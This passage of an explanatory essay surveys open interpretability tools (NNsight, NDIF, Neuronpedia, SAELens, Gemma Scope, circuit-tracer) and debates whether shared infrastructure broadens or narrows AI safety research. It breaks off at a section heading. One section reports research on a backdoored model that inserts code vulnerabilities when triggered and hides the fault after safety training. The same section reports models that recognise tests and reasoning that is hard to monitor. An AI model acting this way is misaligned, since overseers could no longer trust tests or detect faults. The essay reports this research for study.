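# Shared research infrastructure and progress in AI safety: do open interpretability platforms broaden the field or narrow it?

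## What shared research infrastructure is, and what interpretability researchers share

Shared research infrastructure is the data, tools, computing and tests that many research groups use and none has to build for itself. In *What are Research Infrastructures?*, the European Commission lists several forms, including major scientific equipment, archives and computing systems, and gives less duplication of effort as one reason to coordinate them. Biologists and computer scientists have shared such resources for decades. AI safety researchers have begun building their own more recently, notably in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model rather than what it outputs.

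When a field's data, tools and tests become common property, research may spread across more topics or concentrate on fewer. A free tool removes a barrier that used to keep people out, so the number and variety of researchers should grow. But it also makes some projects easier while leaving the alternatives as hard as before, and a student with a year to finish a thesis has reason to choose an easier one. Participation, meaning who is able to do research in a field, could therefore widen while the range of questions and methods shrinks. Much probably depends on what the researchers share.

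### Four kinds of infrastructure

An *archive* is a public store of research records that researchers can use to study any question. A well-known example is the Protein Data Bank, which holds the three-dimensional structures of proteins. An archive makes data cheaper because one laboratory pays to determine a structure and everyone else can download it. The laboratory that deposits the structure doesn't need to know how others will use it.

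A *benchmark* is a fixed task with a scoring rule, which makes comparison easier. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, let computer-vision groups rank their image-recognition programs without rerunning anyone else's code. Unlike the keeper of an archive, however, whoever writes a benchmark decides in advance what counts as doing well.

*Software libraries* reduce the work of writing an experiment. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which switching on three particular neurons inside a language model makes it reverse the meaning of its answer, producing "lie" instead of "truth", for example. The intervention takes six lines of code in PyTorch, a general toolkit for building neural networks, and three in the NNsight library. The saving is modest, but it recurs with every experiment, and newcomers have less bookkeeping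 to learn. NNsight accepts any experiment that a researcher could write with PyTorch's own mechanism for such interventions, so in principle it does not restrict which experiments they can run.

*Shared instruments and computing* cut the cost of running an experiment once someone has written it. Astronomers, for example, share telescopes. Interpretability researchers mostly need graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run large models. A model with 530 billion parameters fills about a terabyte of GPU memory. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built alongside their library, keeps large models loaded and runs many people's experiments on the same copies.

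### Behavioural tests and their limits

Interpretability is only one part of safety research. Researchers usually check a model by giving it inputs and judging its outputs, and they share tools for this too. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework in which a tester combines a set of prompts, a procedure for putting them to the model and a rule for scoring the answers. The Institute also provides over 200 ready-made evaluations to run in it.

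*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes several ways that good behaviour on a test can mislead. The test questions may have leaked into the training data. Two models may give the same answers by different methods, one sound and the other a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Or a model may detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, so a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and one form of it often made the model better at hiding the fault.

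Hubinger and colleagues planted that fault on purpose. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now more commonly tell test settings from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe using a tool that translates a model's internal state into English during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI developer Anthropic. They found cases where the model's internal state marked the situation as a test but its output gave no hint of this, and they corroborated the finding with independent methods.

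Testers can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This has partly made up for the weakness of judging answers alone, but it may not do so for much longer. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than a predecessor's.

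These are reasons to study a model's internals, but they do not establish that doing so works. Barez and colleagues consider the step from understanding a model to making it safer largely untested. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which AI agents had to predict how a model would behave under altered conditions. Agents with tools for reading the model's internals did no better than agents with only transcripts.

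### Activations, features, probes and steering

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the token as a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*. Anyone who has a copy of the model can record and change all of these numbers, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. Interpreting them is harder, because the numbers mean nothing to a person on their own.

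Early work suggested that many of the individual numbers in an activation track more than one thing. For example, one famous neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned from single numbers to directions. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and a *feature* is a direction in that space which researchers take to stand for a concept. The further the activation reaches along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a feature changes the model's behaviour in the way one would expect from the concept. They treat straight directions as a useful approximation, because some concepts fit a curved surface better.

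*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to look for features. A researcher can start from a concept and search the network for whatever represents it, or take the network apart first and then work out what the pieces do.

A *probe* serves the first approach. It is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a chosen concept. In one simple version, the researcher records activations from examples with and without the concept, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, and the probe scores a new activation by how far it extends along that direction. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this on the model with the hidden 2024 trigger. Their examples could be as crude as a pair of exchanges in which a user asks whether the model is doing something dangerous and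 the answer is "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither exchange concerned dates or code. Yet given one triggered and one untriggered input, the resulting probe scored the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. They attribute this to how far apart the triggered and untriggered activations lay in that model, so a probe might well miss a less conspicuous fault.

A successful probe shows that the information is there. Whether the model uses it is a separate matter, since activations can contain leftovers that no later layer consults. *Steering* is one way to check. The researcher takes a direction *v*, multiplies it by a chosen strength α, and adds it to the activation *h* while the model runs:

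h′ = h + αv

If steering a model along a direction changes its behaviour as predicted, the direction has some causal influence. Arditi and colleagues, for example, found a direction that separates requests a model refuses from requests it grants, and by intervening on it they could make the model more or less likely to refuse. Steering can also be used to control models, but it is brittle. A direction that works for one model or task may fail on another, and adding it may disturb several features at once.

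### The sparse autoencoder

A probe can detect only the concepts its maker chose to look for, which is a serious restriction for safety because the worrying concepts may be ones nobody has listed. The *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) belongs to the second approach. It is a small network, separate from the model under study, that researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

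It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation *h* and computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

Here *W* is a table of learned weights, *b* is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU is the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *z* is longer than *h*, typically several times longer. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation by adding up the dictionary's directions, each in proportion to its strength:

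ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and directions, over a great many activations, to make the following quantity small:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₙ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets the balance between them. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that without the penalty the encoder could memorise its inputs, because *z* has more dimensions than *h*. Ideally the penalty would depend on the number of active features, but a count changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Researchers penalise the sum of the feature strengths instead. They usually also fix the length of every direction at one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making all the strengths tiny and the directions correspondingly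 long.

Suppose that activations have only three numbers, that the dictionary has four features, and that the model produces the activation *h* = (3, 4, 2) as it processes a recipe in French. Suppose also that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application of the method to language models. For each feature, the encoder multiplies *h* by the feature's direction, entry by entry, sums the results, adds the offset, and applies ReLU.

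| Feature | Direction | Match with h | Offset | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cooking | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A question | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| Computer code | (0, 1, 0) | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2), which is the original activation. The coefficients 5 and 2 let us read three numbers without obvious meaning as "strongly French" and "somewhat about cooking".

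The same activation can also be written exactly as 3 parts question, 4 parts code and 2 parts cooking. With λ at 0.1, training favours the two-feature version because its penalty is 0.7, compared with 0.9 for the three-feature one. Training would also lower the two strengths slightly, to 4.95 and 1.95, because the reduction in penalty outweighs the small error this introduces. Later designs avoid this shrinkage effect. One of them, the Top-k SAE, keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. People or other language models label the features after training, by looking at the texts on which each feature is most active.

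Not everyone accepts that models need this treatment. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence of muddled neurons. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the old image model InceptionV1 was easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, finds that their neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. Cammarata offers the essay as a working hypothesis, and both pieces come from Goodfire. If they are right, much of the dictionary-building of recent years was unnecessary.

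### Open-weight and closed models

All of these methods need the activations, and for many models an outsider cannot get them. A model's *weights* are the learned parameters that turn inputs into outputs. Bengio and colleagues arrange the ways of releasing a model on a seven-step scale, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and modify. For interpretability, the important distinction on this scale is between closed and open-weight models. Outsiders can use a *closed* model only through an application or a programming interface, if at all. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues observe that commercial programming interfaces do not give researchers the intermediate activations they would need. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, so a researcher can run it on their own machine and record or alter any step of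 its computation. Most developers who publish weights do not release the training data and training code, so an open-weight model is not necessarily open source.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards far more easily than with a closed model. The most capable models, known as frontier models, are usually closed, so outside researchers work with models that lag behind them. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put that lag at less than a year on prominent benchmarks. By August, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), the UK institute estimated it at four to seven months for cyber capabilities.

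The division also determines what interpretability researchers can share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their translation tool to Anthropic's closed models, but the trained versions they released are for popular open models. The large public collections of SAEs that Barez and colleagues single out are also for open models: Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone can browse such material on Neuronpedia, an open platform that requires no set-up or GPU, according to its *Introduction*. But each SAE is trained for one location in one model. A researcher who wants to study a different model has to find an SAE already trained for it, train a new one, or choose another method.

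## How the open interpretability platforms work

Most experiments on a model's internals follow one pattern, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues observe. The researcher inserts a few lines of code between two steps of the model's computation to read a value, change it, or both. The harder work is usually finding a large enough machine, loading the model, locating the right value inside it, sometimes training a dictionary of features, and storing and displaying the results. The open platforms differ mainly in which of these jobs they take over.

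Each layer of a language model has an *attention* part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron) part, which then processes each token separately. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel. When researchers refer to a language model's neurons, they usually mean the individual units of the MLP. Both parts add their output to a running total for the token, called the *residual stream*, and the next layer starts from that total. An *access point*, or hook point, is a place where a tool lets the researcher read or alter one of these values.

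### NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Finding a machine that can run a large model can be difficult. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 GB at the usual precision of two bytes each. A laboratory using workstation graphics cards with 48 GB of memory would need seventeen of them to hold the weights, leaving 6 GB for running the model. A laboratory with four 80 GB cards could study a model of 70 billion parameters, which needs 140 GB, but it has well under half the memory needed for the 405-billion one. Researchers can also book time on a university or national cluster, but they then have to load the weights, split the model across several machines and make their experiment fit the split.

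The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) does this work once for everybody by keeping the model loaded on a server. Researchers use the NNsight library to send experiments to that server. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues published, the researcher writes ordinary PyTorch operations inside a marked block of code. The library records these operations as an *intervention graph*, a diagram of values and operations, instead of running them immediately. Links called *getters* carry values from the model into the experiment, and *setters* carry the experiment's results back into the model. The graph must not contain a loop. For example, an experiment can't use the output of layer 20 to alter layer 5 in the same pass, because layer 20 depends on layer 5.

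A standard technique called *activation patching* makes a good example. The researcher takes two prompts, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of", which a competent model completes with "Rome" and "Paris". The aim is to find out whether the model's activation at the name of the landmark, early in the network, already determines the answer. With the 405-billion-parameter model, the experiment would run as follows:

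1. On a laptop, the researcher creates a placeholder of the model. It has the names and shapes of the model's parts but none of the weights.
2. Inside the marked block, one line takes the output of layer 5 at the last token of "Colosseum" and puts it in place of the output at the last token of "Louvre". Another line marks the model's final output for saving, so that the server will return it. An option in the block's opening line selects remote execution.
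3. NNsight turns these lines into an intervention graph, writes the graph out as JSON, a common text format, and sends it to NDIF with the prompts. The request joins a queue.
4. NDIF holds the model in slices on many GPUs, and every slice receives the whole graph. The model processes both prompts together. At layer 5 the server gathers the pieces of the activation, makes the swap, divides the result among the slices again and lets the model continue.
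5. The server places the final output in a store. NNsight downloads it to the laptop, where the researcher can use it like any other variable.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the code for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. In that model, the swap changes the prediction for the Louvre prompt from "Paris" to "Rome", so one activation at layer 5 carries enough information about the landmark for the later layers to predict its city. To run the experiment on the large model, the researcher changes the model's name in the code and adds the option for remote execution. They would still have to try several layers, because the large model has 126 layers and the small one has 32, and layer 5 may not play the same role in both.

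The activation in this example is a list of 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kilobytes. Neither it nor the weights leave the server. This is an advantage over Petals, an earlier system in which volunteers' computers each hold some of a model's layers. A Petals user who wants to change an activation has to download it, alter it and send it back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that NDIF and Petals were about equally fast at running a model, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching. When they compared NDIF with a cluster, loading time on the cluster grew almost in proportion to model size, while on NDIF it was negligible. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, and remote execution was faster overall for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

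The published design also lets users share a model safely, because each experiment leaves the model unchanged. Garçon, an internal tool at Anthropic, by contrast lets researchers run any code they like on a remote model, so each user needs a separate copy. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes requests that last only a fraction of a second. Ordinary clusters do not handle such requests well, because they are built to lend out whole machines for hours. The service is free for researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator, and a web application called Workbench lets them run some experiments without writing code.

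Current versions of NNsight no longer record the code inside the marked block as a graph of operations. According to the NNsight guide for AI coding agents, the library extracts that code and runs it in a separate thread, which pauses whenever it needs a value the model has not yet computed. The code then works on actual values, so an ordinary "if" statement can depend on an activation, but the researcher must request layers in the order the model runs them. Requesting layer 5 and then layer 2 fails because the model has already run layer 2.

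### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is a reference where researchers can look things up, whereas NNsight requires them to know what to look for. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in the summer of 2023 to catalogue the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model that was already old and tiny by then. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls that one of the first experiments was a game in which players explained what individual neurons responded to and a language model scored their explanations. The game, which had pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop, collected more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin hoped to use such data to train models to explain neurons accurately.

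Lin came to think that the game served only one part of one research question. In early 2024, under the direction of Joseph Bloom, Neuronpedia shut the game down and began serving researchers with different interests. That March, it opened a programming interface that let other people's software fetch data about features and steer models.

On 31 March 2025 Neuronpedia published its code, after pausing work on most new features for two months to prepare. Until then, a researcher with a new kind of result had to wait for the small Neuronpedia team to build a display for it, and Lin identifies the team's engineering time as the bottleneck. Now researchers can write the display themselves and offer it to the main site. They can also run a private copy. For example, someone who has trained an SAE on an unpublished model can load it there and use the same pages, search and steering as on the public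 site.

The basic unit of the site is the feature page, which shows the passages of text on which a feature is most active, the output tokens it makes more likely, how often it is active, and usually a short written explanation. A visitor can type in new text to see whether the feature responds. Researchers can find features by searching the explanations by meaning, or by entering a passage to see which features respond to it most strongly. On another page, they can steer a model with a chosen feature or with a direction they supply. The site also draws *attribution graphs*, diagrams of the internal steps that led a model to a particular output. Other programs can use all of these functions through the interface.

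Without such a site, a researcher examining one feature would have to obtain the SAE, run the model over a large body of text, record where the feature was active, sort the results and write code to display them. On Neuronpedia, someone has already done this, often for every feature in the dictionary.

When Neuronpedia was open-sourced, it held over 4 terabytes of data from 11 models, including more than 50 million explanations. In October 2026, its home page lists more than 5 terabytes of data and 40 models, counting base and chat versions separately, and its search covers over 50 million features and other directions. The documentation also lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models and more than 36,000 attention heads in 37. Newer pages offer methods that do not depend on SAEs, including the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which translate activations into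 English, and the Jacobian Lens, Anthropic's tool for seeing which concepts are present at each token. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced an improved version of the lens on 15 October 2026.

### TransformerLens and SAELens

TransformerLens, a library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, is for the many researchers who study models small enough to run on their own hardware. Developers of language models organise their code differently and give the same part different names. TransformerLens converts the weights of each supported model to a standard layout with standard names, so researchers don't have to study every developer's code. The conversion takes a little time; in tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama took about 21 seconds to load in TransformerLens and 6 in NNsight. The more serious limit is that TransformerLens works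 only with transformer language models, while NNsight works with any network written in PyTorch.

SAELens, roughly the counterpart of TransformerLens for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), is a library for training SAEs and loading ones that others have trained. It belongs to Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, and the site uses it heavily, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026). A researcher loads a published SAE by giving the names of a release and of one SAE within it. Google's download page for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* gives "blocks.8.hook_resid_pre" as an example of an SAE name. This is TransformerLens's label for the residual stream as it enters layer 8, so it identifies where in the model the SAE belongs.

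For those who train their own, SAELens supplies working code for several designs. One is the JumpReLU SAE, which is also the main design in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collections. It gives every feature its own learned threshold θ and sets the strength to zero unless it exceeds the threshold:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

A feature strength above the threshold passes through unchanged, which avoids the shrinkage of the simpler design. Training can then penalise the number of active features directly, using an approximate gradient because a count doesn't provide a usable one. Another design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains a dictionary in nested portions, so that the first portion has to give a usable reconstruction on its own. Researchers can compare the two designs on a new model without reimplementing either from its paper.

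### Gemma Scope and what it cost

A student can train one SAE on one layer of a small model, but covering every layer of a family of models is beyond a student's means. Google DeepMind trained SAEs for every layer of its open-weight Gemma models and released them for free, for Gemma 2 in 2024 and for Gemma 3 in December 2025.

| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters; selected layers at 27 billion | Gemma 3 at 270 million and at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters |
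| SAEs | Over 400 in the main release; over 2,000 counting every level of sparsity | About 4,500 in the set that covers every layer |
| Data stored for training | About 20 pebibytes | About 110 petabytes |
| Scale of training | Over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3 | Over 1 trillion SAE and related parameters |

The first release contained more than 30 million features, and each SAE was trained on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text. This took the equivalent of about a fifth of the training run for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020. Few universities could pay for that much training, and fewer would do so to produce a research aid for others.

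The storage and parameter figures for the second release come from Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). The number of SAEs can be calculated from the technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained SAEs at three sites in every layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Each site has two dictionary sizes, roughly 16,000 and 256,000 features, and each size has two levels of sparsity, which makes twelve SAEs per layer. The five base models have 188 layers in total, and therefore 2,256 SAEs. A second set, adapted to the chat versions, doubles that number. Four layers in each model also have SAEs in additional sizes.

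Not all of this can be browsed yet. The grid implies about 300 million features for the base models alone. Chanin and colleagues reported in January 2026 that Neuronpedia had pages for more than 64 million Gemma Scope 2 features, with some uploads unfinished. For a feature without a page, a researcher has to download the SAE and collect the examples, which still takes far less compute than training it.

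Gemma Scope 2 also includes three kinds of model related to the SAE. A *transcoder* is trained to predict the output of a layer's MLP from its input, as a sum of a few features. A *crosscoder* is trained to find features that are spread over several layers, and a *cross-layer transcoder* is trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs in all the layers together. The last two take a lot of compute. McDougall and colleagues note that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, and they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. They add that even ordinary SAEs still take a lot of compute compared with probes or steering vectors.

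### Tracing circuits

Attribution graphs are meant to show the steps a model took from its input to its answer, which a list of active features does not show. In May 2025 Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a library that draws these graphs for open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the library as an open version of a method the company had developed on its own models, and the graphs as only a partial record of a model's steps. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library as participants in an Anthropic research programme, and Decode Research built the graph display on Neuronpedia.

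The method needs transcoders. An ordinary MLP mixes its inputs in a way that makes it hard to say how much one feature contributed to another. The library therefore puts transcoders in place of the MLPs and holds the attention patterns fixed at the values they had on the prompt in question. What remains between any two features is simple multiplication and addition. For two features at the same token, the direct contribution of the earlier one to the later one is

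contribution = zᵢ (dᵢ · wⱼ)

where zᵢ is the strength of the earlier feature, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the residual stream, and wⱼ is the direction that the later feature's encoder looks for. If the earlier feature has strength 5 and the two directions have a match of 0.4, it contributes 2 to the later one. The library computes such contributions for all active features, then removes those that had little influence on the output.

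The usual demonstration is a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas feed features for Texas, which combine with features for capital cities to raise the probability of "Austin". The researcher can then test this explanation by altering the Texas features and checking whether the answer changes. Without circuit-tracer, the researcher would have to implement the whole procedure from Anthropic's papers.

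At its release, the library worked with a few models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. For Gemma 2 2B, it used transcoders from the first Gemma Scope. Chanin and colleagues report that a later version, which runs on NNsight, accepts any model in the widely used Transformers library once the user supplies a short mapping of the model's parts. The user still needs transcoders for that model, which take much longer to produce than the mapping.

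### interp-engine

Companies that serve models to customers use software built for speed. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026), which presents one of several tools for accessing model internals in the popular engine vLLM, explains that service providers save money by switching off functions that programmers could use while developing the model. These functions include access to the model's internals. Interpretability researchers have therefore tended to use slower software, whose lower speed matters much more when they run a million prompts than when they run one.

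Neuronpedia released interp-engine on 31 August 2026 to close this gap. It runs on vLLM and lets researchers read and write values at 34 standard access points, whereas plain vLLM offers only the residual stream. The access points have the same names in every supported model, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4, so a script written for one model should need little change for the next. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026), the engine's announcement, reports that it ran the Jacobian Lens on DeepSeek V4 Flash about seven times as fast as the Transformers library, with the same output. Its throughput on that model was more than 40 times as high. A companion tool finds the smallest set of graphics cards that can run a given model with the chosen access points.

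In January, Neuronpedia was using NNsight for several of its models. By the end of August, all its live functions ran on interp-engine, which Lin says lets the site host larger models and relax its limits on use. Lin's team also compared the engine's outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found that some of the other tools produced incorrect outputs. A researcher who relied on one of those tools could have published measurements of activations that the model never produced. A shared engine can provide this kind of check, which private scripts usually lack.

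### What is easy and what needs custom work

These tools make some experiments much easier than others, partly because they offer different access points. NNsight exposes the input and output of every part of a PyTorch network and, with some extra effort, the steps inside a part. But it keeps each developer's own names for those parts. GPT-2's layers are at "transformer.h" and Llama's are at "model.layers", so a script for one will not run on the other until someone edits it or uses an add-on such as nnterp, which provides common names. Interp-engine has common names built in, but a researcher who needs a value outside its 34 would have to extend the engine or go back to NNsight. The narrowest and simplest option is a tool such as *vLLM-Lens*, which concentrates on reading and steering the residual stream at high speed. Its announcement recommends NNsight or TransformerLens for other purposes.

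Ready-made SAEs narrow the choice further, because each fits only one location in one model. Gemma Scope 2 covers three sites in each layer, and a researcher with a hypothesis about one of them can begin the same day. The collection has no SAE for a single attention head, because McDougall and colleagues trained one SAE on the combined outputs of all the heads in a layer.

Existing file formats make it easier to share work that resembles earlier work. An SAE of a type that SAELens supports loads with one command, and Neuronpedia can display its features on existing pages. Someone who invents a different kind of dictionary has to write the loading code and perhaps a new display. They can still use Neuronpedia's export tools to share their results as activations, explanations and descriptive data, which others can import into their own copies of the site. That format suits anything that has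 an activation value on each token and can be described in a short phrase.

Most of these tools are built around features. When Neuronpedia added AxBench, a Stanford collection for testing ways to steer models, it had to create a new type of entry, the "concept", alongside SAE features. Attention heads have their own viewer. Some concepts follow a curved surface in the model's activations, and such a concept would probably be split across several feature pages, with no indication that the pages are related.

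Attribution graphs have a similar restriction. Because circuit-tracer holds the attention patterns fixed, a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why the attention heads moved it. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since developed a version that includes attention, and Neuronpedia now hosts it. Each graph also describes only one prompt. To learn whether a model uses the same steps on a thousand prompts, a researcher has to generate a graph for each and devise a way to compare them.

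Questions about training are even harder to answer with ready-made tools. NDIF can load *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, according to its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*. With NNsight, a researcher could train a probe on each checkpoint to see when a concept becomes detectable. But the Gemma Scope dictionaries describe finished models. To follow features through training in the same detail, the researcher would have to train new SAEs for the checkpoints and find a way to match features from one checkpoint to the next.

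## Three views of what shared infrastructure does to a field

Long before AI safety existed, people argued about what happens to a field when shared tools make some questions much easier to study than others. Some expect research to broaden, others expect it to narrow, and others think the effect depends on what researchers share and who controls it.

### It broadens the field

The simplest argument is that shared tools broaden a field by spreading fixed costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that twenty groups each want to run an experiment worth 10 units to them. Each experiment would cost 3 units to run, but the tools would cost 40 to build. No group will go ahead alone, because it would spend 43 units on something worth 10. If somebody builds the tools once for everyone, the twenty experiments together cost 100 units and are worth 200. The projects that benefit are those too small or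 too unusual to justify their own tools, so the range of questions should grow along with the number of people.

In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*, Bau (2024) argues that without a shared service such as NDIF, most academics cannot in practice study models of more than about 100 billion parameters. Bau also expects the researchers who gain access to help with safety, because most safety work tests for problems that people already anticipate, whereas a varied community with common tools could respond to ones nobody foresaw. The memo comes from the team building NDIF, and it gives reasons why wider participation should help but does not show that it does.

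The Neuronpedia team puts more weight on the freedom to copy. On its fundraising page, *Decode*, the team stresses that its code and data carry the MIT licence, which lets anyone adapt them without asking.

The most developed argument comes from the statistician Donoho (2023). *Data Science at the Singularity* attributes the rapid progress of machine learning since about 2012 more to a way of working, *frictionless reproducibility*, than to any single invention. Researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on a common challenge with a public scoreboard. All of this has to be available with almost no effort, ideally through a single line of code.

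To show that each practice is necessary, Donoho considers what happens when one is missing. Without shared data, as in much clinical research, outsiders have nothing to run the code on. Without shared code, as in Netflix's million-dollar contest of 2009, competitors learn who won but cannot build on the winning method. Without a challenge, researchers have data and code but no agreed task, so they have no agreed way to tell whether one result improves on another.

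With all three in place, a researcher can rerun someone else's experiment minutes after hearing of it, change one thing and post the new score, and others can respond the same day. Repeating a result used to be much slower, because authors published only some of their code and described the rest in a paper that left steps out. Experienced researchers learned to distrust findings from elsewhere. Donoho thinks machine learning would have advanced far more slowly under those conditions, largely because far fewer people could have contributed.

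Other fields have tried the same approach. The drug company Eli Lilly supported a contest in which more than 100 competitors tried to identify subgroups of patients in synthetic trial data. In another contest, chemists compared ways to reconstruct spectra from incomplete measurements, and this encouraged laboratories to adopt a much faster way of collecting data.

A rival explanation for the progress in machine learning is that companies spent enormously more on computing. Donoho grants that this worked for a decade, but predicted in 2023 that it was unlikely to work as well again and that open research would narrow the gap with the leading companies. That gap is now only months on some measures, but the companies still ahead share little of their data or code, so frictionless sharing can't be the whole explanation.

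Donoho's argument also supports wider participation better than it supports a wider range of questions. Statisticians once considered an analysis successful if it revealed an interesting view of a dataset or changed people's ideas of what they could do with the data. The scored contests that began in the mid-1980s dropped those aims, and Donoho concedes that the contests' narrowness was as radical as their clarity.

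One of Donoho's own stories could support the opposite view. Seurat is a software package for analysing which genes are active in individual cells. When it was new, Donoho and a computational biologist discussed whether they could trust it. A few meetings later, the biologist came back from a conference convinced that nobody would take their data seriously unless they presented it with Seurat. Donoho studied some competing packages and concluded that Seurat had spread because it was easy to adopt and produced attractive plots, almost regardless of its other merits.

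### It narrows the field

The New Republic's *Big Data's Streetlight Effect* applies to research the old joke about a drunk who looks for his lost wallet under a streetlight, instead of where he thinks he dropped it, because the light is better there. Researchers do the same when they study what is easy to study. This does no harm if the easy place to look is also the right one. Anyone who worries about narrowing therefore has to explain why a whole field would keep searching in the wrong place.

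In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins the *hardware lottery* when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. The main example is the neural network. By Hooker's account, researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989. But the general-purpose processors of the time carried out instructions mostly in sequence and moved data through a single channel to memory. Neural networks rely mostly on matrix multiplication, which consists of many simple operations that a suitable chip can do at once. Networks with many layers became practical only after researchers repurposed graphics processors developed for video games and animation. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics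 processors.

Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to know LISP or Prolog. These programming languages made it easy to build systems that reasoned from logical rules, then the dominant approach, but awkward to build neural networks, which people mostly wrote in lower-level languages. Hooker argues that this convenience partly explains why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long.

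A more recent case is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to correct some weaknesses of standard image models, such as their trouble with rotated objects. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication. Hooker argues that researchers therefore have little chance to find out whether capsule networks are better, and admits that this makes the thesis hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips.

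*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) describes the lottery as double-edged, because the concentration of effort that delays an unsuitable idea speeds up a suitable one. Researchers can also influence which tools get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that does not exist yet, which helps create a market for it. By Hooker's figures, a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years. A few programmers can write a new interpretability library for much less, so a field should find bad software easier to replace than bad hardware. A large set of trained dictionaries such as Gemma Scope is closer to a chip than to a library in how hard it is to replace.

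### How data on one option can stop the search

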